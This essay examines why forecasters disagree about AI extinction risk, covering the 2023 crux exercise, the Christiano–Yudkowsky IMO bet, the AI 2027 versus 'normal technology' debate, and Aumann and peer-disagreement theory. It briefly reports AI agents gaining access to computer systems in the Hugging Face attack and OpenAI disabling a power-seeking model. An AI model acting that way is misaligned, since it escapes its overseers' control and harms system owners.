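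These medians are only a rough guide, but they show how a crux that should narrow the gap between two groups on average can widen it once the answer is known. If the participants have updated as they predicted, they probably disagree by more percentage points now than they did in 2023.

The attack falls far short of the threshold in the question about deaths and damage. The 2023 participants used "warning shot" for an event that kills more than 10,000 people or does more than $10 billion of damage within three days. The published accounts of the attack describe agents gaining access to computer systems, but no deaths or losses on that scale. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), where she gives her personal view. A high threshold makes a question easy to resolve, but the answer can remain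 "no" even after an event that surprises a specialist.

### A famous problem in mathematics

The mathematics question covers the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million award. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is on both lists. The only formality left is for a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers to confirm that prompts to an AI system produced "the key pieces of a solution."

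This was one of the few questions on which the skeptics expected more from AI than the concerned group did, although both groups thought a "yes" was unlikely. The answer should barely affect their views on extinction. The concerned group's median would be 20% after a "yes" and 23.75% after a "no", while the skeptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%. Compared with a "no", a "yes" would lower the concerned group's odds by about a fifth and raise the skeptics' by about a fifth.

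Participants spent about ten minutes on this question and gave only brief reasons, so the explanation has to be inferred from their other arguments. Both groups already expected AI to become extremely capable by 2100. A great proof in 2026 is evidence that this will happen sooner, but it doesn't address the skeptics' main doubts about whether such an AI would want to kill everyone, could do so, and would gain enough power to try.

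The concerned group might even see an AI that can solve hard problems when asked as mildly good news, since researchers could use it to work on alignment. That may be why the group's median would fall, though the difference is small enough that one or two people's quick guesses could explain it.

By the skeptics' own account in 2023, AI's progress in mathematics shouldn't have shaken their views, even if others find it alarming. If their forecasts have risen a lot since November, either they misjudged what would change their minds or something else has changed them.

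### Can AI forecast better than the superforecasters?

The forecasting question can't resolve early because it is about how an AI system would perform in 2030. The system would have to be "more accurate than the median forecast from a team of 10 superforecasters" on 100 questions. Half would be about things with long historical records to extrapolate from, like the price of oil, and half about things without them, like a close mayoral election in a small town.

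AI is already near this standard. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best human forecasters slightly ahead of AI but predicted parity within about six months. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* has the closest match to the 2023 question. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025. If AI keeps improving at anything like this rate, it will pass the test long before 2030, although the skeptics gave that only a 19% chance.

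### How accurate were the forecasts from 2022?

A few early answers from the 2023 exercise can't establish which group forecasts better, especially when only the "yes" answers have come in. The 2022 tournament provides a larger sample, because 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred:

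| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

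Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times that of the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, this would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. Because a general acceleration in AI would produce all four at once, the evidence is weaker than four independent results would provide, though stronger than one result would.

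The experts also expected rapid progress in climate technology, but it came more slowly than they predicted. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tons that year, while the experts had predicted 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. Someone who usually expects new technology to arrive quickly will seem better at forecasting AI than hydrogen, whichever field they understand better.

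The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and on average neither group's members beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, this is a reason for caution about anyone's forecast for 2100, since even skilled forecasters added little to a trend line over three years. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend line either.

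The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore doesn't help a reader choose between 0.1% and 25%.

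This result is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because the accuracy scores combine AI questions with questions about climate, weapons and energy. Someone who was right about AI but wrong about hydrogen could have ended up in the middle. Scores on AI questions alone might correlate with worry about AI, but four closely related results are too few to rank individuals. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. But whoever forecasts AI progress best won't necessarily have the better forecast of extinction.

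### Has anyone changed their mind?

Nobody appears to have published a new survey of the 22 participants. Eight of the skeptics forecast again for *Conditional Trees*, but that was no later than 2024, well before the Hugging Face attack or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to a summary of its *Introducing LEAP*, the experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast those effects will come. Because LEAP surveys its panel repeatedly, it can show whether opinions are changing. But nothing published from it compares what the 2023 participants believe today with what they said they would believe.

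Two disputes about LEAP also show how easily a survey's wording or summary can misrepresent respondents' views. The institute revised its report after a reader found an error in how it presented a question about predicting other people's judgments. In February 2026, it published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report "tells a very different story from the summary."

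Informal reactions to the Hugging Face attack don't settle the matter either. The attack surprised Cotra, but one LessWrong commenter wrote that what happened "was already predicted long ago," even if the details were new. People who expected such an event have little reason to become more worried. The concerned group's forecasts for the METR question fit this pattern, since its median after a "yes" would be 25%, the same as at the start of the exercise. The skeptics' median would rise tenfold, so their reactions would be much more informative, but no one has collected them.

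No one has yet run the central test of the 2023 method, which is whether people update as they said they would. The only early evidence is discouraging, because during the exercise some concerned participants reacted more strongly to policy news than the group's conditional forecasts had implied.

The institute could easily run a first version of the test, because it has each participant's conditional forecasts on file. It could ask the same people whether they accept that OpenAI disabled a power-seeking model, and what they now think the risk is. If a skeptic had said that such an event would double their forecast, but left it unchanged after agreeing that the event had happened, they would need to explain why.

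But the comparison would be hard to interpret, because each conditional forecast considered only one event, and the participants have since seen the attack, the proof and three years of other news. If someone said they would go to 30% and is now at 40%, the extra ten points could be a reasonable response to the other events. The institute could reduce this problem by asking people for new conditional forecasts shortly before a major evaluation is due, and for their actual forecasts a few days after it appears.

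## Have other attempts to find cruxes about AI done better?

Other attempts have produced things the 2023 exercise didn't, including a bet whose deadline has since passed and a list of policies that both sides of one dispute support. But none appears to have brought committed opponents' forecasts of catastrophe together. The largest recorded shifts were among people fairly new to the subject and took about an hour.

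### Looking for a bet in 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In late 2021 he debated other researchers in long chatroom conversations, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited. Two of his opponents, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, were also among the five alignment researchers in the 2023 exercise's most divergent question.

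According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about how far to trust abstractions such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. Yudkowsky thought such ideas applied to the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong, or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. Ingrid and Ben had the same trouble with untested arguments. Such disputes are hard to turn into questions that can be settled by a set date.

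Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human abilities to far greater ones. Christiano expected it to be gradual, and Yudkowsky expected it to be abrupt. A gradual takeoff should show signs years in advance, so this looked like a promising subject for a bet. Their positions were closer than they sound, since Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

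Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on anything to do with AI, science or technology, but the two struggled to find a disagreement. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed three events he had thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model, and the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ended. He had misjudged Christiano's view on two of them. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn that much, and didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI.

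Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about the economy, but a bet on it would have been awkward to settle. Christiano would win if the economy doubled, while Yudkowsky could win only once there was clearly too little time left for it to double before the world ended. By then, the winnings would be of little use to him.

The one clear disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would win gold under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

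Christiano then wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. He didn't say what he would conclude from no medal, but those figures follow from the rule that his conditional forecasts must average out to his current one:

| Christiano's estimate | In 2022 | After a gold medal | After no gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
| A hard (very fast) takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

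On the scale that Rosenberg and colleagues used, the medal question scored about 1.3% of the maximum for how much it would inform Christiano's view of takeoff. The METR question scored almost the same for the median member of the concerned group in 2023, though for their view of catastrophe rather than takeoff. By this measure, two people talking in a chatroom found a question about as informative as one of the best from an eight-week project.

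Christiano didn't give it much weight. He had never worked on automated theorem proving and called the prediction "mostly just a brute test" of one intuition. He thought other questions would reveal far more about how AI progress works, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found a disagreement on any of them. The stakes were small. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so a gold medal would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, while no medal would raise Christiano's by about a tenth. Someone who had trusted Christiano ten times as much as Yudkowsky would still trust him five times as much after he lost. One reader thought even this was far too large a change, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

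### What the gold medal settled

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for a gold medal. Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, thought the result of the bet was not clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did.

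Yudkowsky won, though, on the question they had both given a probability for. Before the contest, Christiano had posted detailed rules on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. For example, they covered how long a system could run and whether a company could adjust it after seeing the problems. According to a reader's comment on his 2022 post, Christiano confirmed the result and the market resolved "yes". Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have published any conclusion from it.

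Christiano said in 2022 that a gold medal won without solving the hardest problem would move his estimate in the same direction, but by less. If nothing else had changed, his estimate for transformative AI by 2040 should have ended up between 25% and 40%. But he wrote before the contest that progress in mathematics had already been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he had probably raised his estimate by then. Without his estimates from just before and just after the contest, nobody can check whether he updated as he said he would.

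The medal also came by a different route from the one he had worried about most, which was an automated theorem prover winning gold in an easy year. He had thought a win would suggest that takeoff depended more on engineering effort than on the steady scaling of machine learning. Google and OpenAI used language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. That is arguably stronger evidence that powerful AI is coming soon, and weaker evidence for his point about engineering. A conditional forecast made years in advance has to cover every way the event might happen, and the actual way may call for a different update.

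The question also depended heavily on which problems the organizers chose. A former Olympiad medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest warned Christiano in 2022 that machines could solve many geometry and algebra problems mechanically, so an AI might win gold without coming close to solving the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved in the actual contest were no harder than ones it could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved by then.

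One reader of Christiano's post commented that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were," which is a fair criticism of the bet as a crux. Christiano and Yudkowsky had picked the question because they disagreed about it, and it was only loosely connected to their argument about takeoff. The bet did have a deadline and clear rules, and the loser accepted the result, which is more than most of the adversarial collaborations in science achieved.

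### Two camps that agree about the next few years

In April 2025, two widely read publications described very different futures. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without becoming a separate superintelligent species. The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calling the disagreement "paradigmatic." It expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thought this would make the other side's claims about AI's limits irrelevant.

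That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future. "We were all quite surprised when the effort failed," they wrote in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. Unlike the two groups of 2023, the two sides hardly disagreed about the years before 2030.

After failing to find cruxes, the two sides listed eleven points on which they agreed. Both expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Yet neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI," meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well as the best of them, would probably not arrive before 2029. They thought AI would be a normal technology until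 then, but that strong AGI would not be one if it arrived within the next decade.

The last point is less of a concession than it seems, because it nearly follows from the definition of strong AGI. But it narrows the argument to whether strong AGI will arrive within a decade. That question is a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that their framework will have failed if strong AGI arrives by then. However, it nearly restates the original disagreement, like the crux that Tyre's pair found in their argument about advertising.

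The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the essay think strong AGI within a decade is more likely than not. They had, however, moved somewhat toward the other side since April:

| Median date for strong AGI | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

They attribute the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and don't mention being persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor. A large gap also remained, with Narayanan and Kapoor expecting people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty more years.

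Recursive self-improvement is a more useful candidate for a crux, because researchers can watch for it. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to hold it back, but they concede that their "whole thesis" is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. The essay doesn't include a matching concession from the *AI 2027* side, such as how long AI could do most AI research without an explosion in progress before they gave up their view. One reader asked both sides what evidence from the next two or three years would change their minds most. The essay had said only that the two sides were working together on ways to measure which future was coming.

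According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This commitment has a date, but it needs a precise definition of "worked". An assistant that books most trips correctly but occasionally sends someone to London instead of Paris could count as a success or a failure.

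A year after the joint essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why they didn't discuss recursive self-improvement much, but measuring progress toward it is now first on the organization's research agenda. A project called CRUX tests whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In its first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

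Kapoor and colleagues have changed what they study more than what they expect. They say they take self-improvement seriously because their view of AI progress differs from the one behind most forecasts. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Even so, testing the claim that would most damage their position is a good response to finding a crux.

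### Agreeing on policy

Most of the other agreements in the Asterisk essay are about what people should do. Both sides want independent audits of advanced AI, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers. They also agree that secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it.

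People can support all of this while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is. An audit is useful whether AI is about to become superhuman or is merely a powerful product with faults. Ingrid and Ben could agree about the pause for a similar reason.

Policies with bigger downsides are harder to agree on this way, and the list doesn't include any limit on how fast companies develop AI. Someone who thinks strong AGI may arrive in 2030 has much more reason to accept the downsides of a slowdown than someone who expects decades of gradual change. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues criticized people who treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI does become far more capable, other controls will help manage the effects of imperfectly aligned systems, while *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

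### An hour with a Harvard audience

The people in these disputes had all thought about AI for years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied an audience that included people much newer to the subject. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that AI threatens everyone's survival. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

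About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching anonymous surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate average changes:

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
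|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, also gave a higher answer the second time. The median for the whole audience rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median overstates the effect, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

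The pattern across the groups fits the idea that people respond to arguments that are new to them. Someone who read the case for AI risk years ago has already taken it into account, so hearing it again shouldn't change their estimate much. Most of the 2023 skeptics had spent months on the subject in the 2022 tournament, so their small changes don't necessarily show that they were less open-minded than the Harvard newcomers. The apparent reversal among experts is much less certain because it comes from only two people.

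The talk changed many people's minds, but it also left the audience more divided. Before it, people who knew a lot about the subject gave similar estimates to those who knew little. Afterwards, the less familiar groups tended to give higher ones. The study measured how people responded to one side's case, and nobody in the audience had to find a crux with an opponent.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change the arguments caused. The study had no control group, and the second survey came straight after the event, so the effect may have faded within days. After hearing about extinction for an hour, people may have felt some pressure to report more concern, even anonymously. Soares had an interest in the result because he was the speaker and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign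 of real updating. But a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern whether or not the arguments were sound. A better test would randomly assign newcomers to hear Soares or an equally capable skeptic, then survey them again months later.

The audience was unusual too, since it had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard audience's starting median was about ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, which asked a similar question but didn't assume companies would face little interference. Even this audience agreed much more on priorities than on probabilities. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 43% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 40%.

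### Time, commitment and publicity

Spending longer on a disagreement doesn't seem to be enough. The newcomers at Harvard changed their answers more in an hour than most of the 2023 participants did in eight weeks, but they also had much more to learn and much less invested in their answers. An anonymous visitor to a book talk can go from 50% to 70% without explaining it to anyone, whereas Yudkowsky or Narayanan would have to explain such a change to thousands of readers, and it might affect their work. The Harvard study can't separate the effect of knowing less from the effect of having less invested, because the people who knew most about AI risk were probably also the most invested in their views.

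People sometimes change their minds in public, though publicity may discourage it. *AI 2027* made its forecasters famous for the dates they gave, and within months they published later ones. Christiano publicly confirmed that he had lost a bet. It probably helped that he had put his probability and rules in writing, since denying the result would have been worse for him than conceding it. Publicity gives people more incentive to accept the result of a test than to volunteer doubts during an argument.

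How a discussion is written up also affects how much disagreement readers see. The 2021 logs recorded the argument almost as it happened, including each misunderstanding. For the joint essay, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft from his conversations with both sides. The group then rewrote it until everyone was satisfied. That process makes it easier to find wording both sides can accept, but it also removes any claim that only one side believes. The essay is therefore good evidence of what the two camps have in common, but it probably understates how much they disagree.

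## Does the failure to converge count against looking for cruxes?

People often recommend looking for cruxes because they expect it to bring reasonable people closer together. In 2023, 22 capable people looked for cruxes over eight weeks, and at the end the concerned group's median forecast was still about 170 times the skeptics'. A critic can therefore argue that the practice doesn't work or that the participants weren't being reasonable.

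The critic is right that the two groups stayed far apart, but the rest of the argument is weaker. The gap between the groups' medians shrank by only about a twelfth in log odds, and the discussions may not have caused even that.

### How thorough was the search?

Searching for cruxes took up only part of the participants' time. Someone who forecast every crux question at the suggested pace and joined a call every two weeks would have spent about fourteen hours on those two activities. Some of the forum threads were about cruxes too, so this is only a rough guide.

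The participants were also looking for an unusual kind of crux. CFAR only requires that a claim would change someone's mind, while participants in the 2023 exercise mostly looked for questions that would be answered by 2030. Flint and Pascal found a claim that mattered to both of them, about how much of an AI's resources it would take to kill everyone, but no event before 2030 could settle it.

A more basic problem for the critic is that finding a crux shouldn't change a consistent person's forecast. Alice, the imaginary forecaster, stays at 20% after writing down her two conditional forecasts, because they average to that number. She should change her forecast when she learns the answer to the crux question, and in May 2023 most of the participants' questions were still years from being answered. Even if they had found a question certain to end their disagreement in 2030, they could reasonably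 have finished the project as far apart as they began.

People sometimes change their minds while looking for cruxes, when they notice a mistake or hear an argument they hadn't considered. The 2023 participants changed their minds little. Whether they should have done so more depends on how much reasonable people should adjust their views when others disagree with them.

### What Aumann proved

The best-known reason to think that lasting disagreement is a fault is a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), he proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then the estimates are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives before seeing the evidence. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

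Aumann illustrates this with a coin that might be biased. Two people start out thinking every degree of bias is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so they now put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. If they tell each other these numbers and nothing else, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Reaching agreement is harder if neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin. Three heads in four tosses would also give an estimate of 2/3, so you can't tell from the number how much evidence is behind it. The two would have to revise their estimates and exchange them again, perhaps several times, but Aumann's result implies that they would end up with the same estimate.

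Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Suppose someone draws one of four balls, numbered 1 to 4, and Omar and Lucy each estimate the chance that its number is 1 or 4. Omar learns only whether the number is above 2. Lucy learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Omar's estimate is 1/2 and Lucy's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. The estimates still differ because, as far as Lucy knows, the number could be 3, and in that case Omar wouldn't know her estimate.

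The difference disappears once they talk. Lucy says 1/3, which tells Omar that the ball isn't 4. He already knew that, so he stays at 1/2. But if the ball had been 3, he would have dropped to zero. So when he repeats 1/2, Lucy can rule out ball 3, and she moves to 1/2 as well. The example is adapted from one of Aumann's, and it shows how much people can learn just from hearing that someone hasn't changed their estimate.

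In a paper quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson write that "according to well-known theory, such honest disagreement is impossible." They reason that another person's opinion sums up everything that person knows, so learning it should cancel out any difference in information. They also note that Aumann's theorem depends on many strong assumptions. A reader who overlooked those assumptions might conclude that the 2023 participants, who argued for weeks on a shared forum, must have been irrational or dishonest.

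### Which of Aumann's conditions failed?

The participants came fairly close to common knowledge of each other's forecasts, since they posted their reasoning on the forum and discussed it on calls. But Aumann adds that people who tell each other their estimates must also trust each other. Omar would have learned much less from Lucy's estimate of 1/3 if he had suspected her of guessing. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups largely didn't trust each other's analyses.

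The groups also lacked a common prior. Rosenberg and colleagues think they "started with different priors" and got little new evidence from talking to each other. Two perfect reasoners whose odds began 333-fold apart could share everything they had read, weigh it all identically, and still be 333-fold apart.

A critic could reply that having a different prior is itself a fault. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann was more cautious. He pointed out that people who respect each other do "disagree heartily" about probabilities, which might count against Harsanyi's view, but might also mean that each suspects the other of systematic mistakes, such as ignoring unpleasant information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and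 Sandberg, 2016) also treats the assumption of identical priors as problematic in practice.

If Harsanyi was right and the two groups had the same information, at least one of them started from an unjustified prior. That is quite possible, but the failure to converge doesn't show which group it was.

Even a common prior may not be enough. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge:

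- which prior the two people share
- that both update on it by the standard rule
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it
- that both update only on things that are true

Lederman shows that weakening any one of these conditions in natural ways allows people with the same prior to keep disagreeing. Real forecasters don't come close to meeting all four. The concerned group's median reaction to two escalating AI disasters changed direction between the ten-minute forecast and the one-hour forecast, so a participant could hardly be certain that everyone else updated by the standard rule.

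The theorem does imply that people who accept that they have the same prior and trust each other's reasoning can't dismiss a 250-fold difference, but the 2023 participants accepted neither condition.

### Should they have met in the middle?

Philosophers have argued about a simpler case that doesn't depend on Aumann's conditions. Two people have the same evidence and consider each other peers, meaning roughly that each thinks the other is as likely as they are to be right if they disagree. The conciliatory view is that both should move their opinions closer together, while the steadfast view is that at least one of them may keep their original opinion.

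Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strong conciliatory view on which peers should give each other's opinions equal weight. His main argument starts with two friends watching a horse race. They consider each other equally good judges, but one is confident that Horse A won and the other that Horse B did. Suppose each may reasonably remain 70% sure of being right. After a hundred such disagreements, each could conclude that they had been right about seventy times and were therefore the better judge. Elga considers it absurd that they could reach this conclusion without checking a single result.

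The equal weight view has exceptions. Elga borrows an example from David Christensen, another philosopher with conciliatory views, in which two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner. One gets $28 and the other $280. The first can reasonably stay confident, because they would have said beforehand that an absurd answer was probably wrong. But if each friend finds the other's answer equally absurd, and each has sometimes been right in past disputes of this kind, they should give the two answers equal weight. The skeptics and the concerned group are closer to this second case, since each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

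It isn't obvious what meeting in the middle would mean for forecasts of 0.10% and 25%. Two natural methods give answers seven times apart:

| Method | Shared forecast | Skeptic's odds | Concerned person's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 12.55% | Rise 143-fold | Fall 2.3-fold |
| Average the log odds | 1.8% | Rise 18-fold | Fall 18-fold |

Averaging the probabilities makes sense for someone who thinks there is an even chance that each forecast is the right one to hold, but the skeptic then makes most of the concession. If they average the log odds instead, both people change their minds by an amount that would take equally strong evidence to justify. They also get the same result whether they compromise before or after seeing new evidence, provided they weigh it the same way. With averaged probabilities, the order matters. If new evidence multiplied the odds of catastrophe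 by ten, they would reach 59% by compromising before seeing it and 39% by compromising afterwards.

Lohn recommends a version of the log-odds method for experts who have assessed the same evidence. By that method, the median concerned participant and the median skeptic should both have ended up at 1.8%, but they ended up at 20% and 0.12% respectively.

### Were they peers?

Elga doesn't think his view requires compromise in most real disputes. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have already argued about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of those questions. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it, and so doesn't consider her a peer on that subject.

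Disputes about AI also involve disagreements on related questions. Blake disagreed with Wesley about extinction, and also about how far to trust theoretical arguments and what history shows about predictions of disaster. If Blake thought Wesley was wrong about those related questions, then by Elga's standard Blake had no duty to move halfway toward Wesley's view on extinction.

This exception is convenient because the longer two people argue, the more related questions they find to disagree about, and the easier it becomes for each to rate the other's judgment below their own. A search for cruxes could make this worse by bringing those questions into the open. One remedy suggested by Elga's own argument is to look for evidence about the other person's judgment that doesn't depend on the dispute. Experts and superforecasters made similarly accurate short-range forecasts in the 2022 tournament,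 which gives people in each camp some reason to respect the other, though not everyone in the 2023 exercise had taken part in the tournament.

Kelly (2006) uses a stricter definition, which also requires peers to have had the same exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. A superforecaster who has read about AI for a few months and a researcher who has worked on its safety for years aren't peers by this definition. But according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Jonathan Matheson applies his equal weight view to everyday disagreements as well as idealized ones, and accepts that the result is widespread skepticism.

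The steadfast view starts from the quality of each person's reasoning. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% risk, one person arrives at 20%, and another makes a mistake and arrives at 0.1%. On the equal weight view, both should compromise, which gives the mistake as much weight as the correct answer. Elga describes an alternative, associated with Thomas Kelly, on which the person who reasoned correctly may keep their estimate and the other should revise theirs. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly argues that people should believe what their total evidence supports, which can include the fact that someone else disagrees as well as the original evidence.

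Both sides have a point. *More hope for conciliationism* explains that the problem is hard to resolve because someone who moves toward the other side's view seems to ignore the original evidence, while someone who doesn't move seems to ignore the evidence that they may have made a mistake.

Philosophers of disagreement haven't converged either. Kelly, in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, finds it unsettling that people he respects reject his view, but doesn't think this gives him a good reason to doubt it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that conciliatory views can lead to incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself. He now thinks people should move toward their opponents' views on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement.

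On either view, an outsider can't show that the 2023 participants were unreasonable. If Kelly is right, one group may have been entitled to keep its position, but we can't tell which from the fact that it didn't move. If Elga is right, the answer depends on whether the two sides had good independent reasons not to treat each other as peers, and the exercise didn't collect those reasons. Given how little anyone knows about 2100, I think some movement from both sides would have been more reasonable than almost none, but how much is a matter of judgment.

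### Would agreement have been a good result?

People can easily reach agreement without learning anything. In 2023, one skeptic doubled a very low forecast because most other people's forecasts were higher. If everyone had moved toward the others for the same reason until their forecasts matched, the exercise would have looked successful, but nobody would have known any more about AI.

One argument for compromise is that an average forecast tends to score better than the individual forecasts do on average. For example, the average of 0.1% and 25% is 12.55%, which does better by the logarithmic score whether or not a catastrophe happens. If one happened, the two forecasts would average −1.80 and 12.55% would score −0.90. If none happened, they would average −0.063 and 12.55% would score −0.058. But a reader can calculate the average without either forecaster changing their forecast, and the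 separate forecasts also show how much they disagree.

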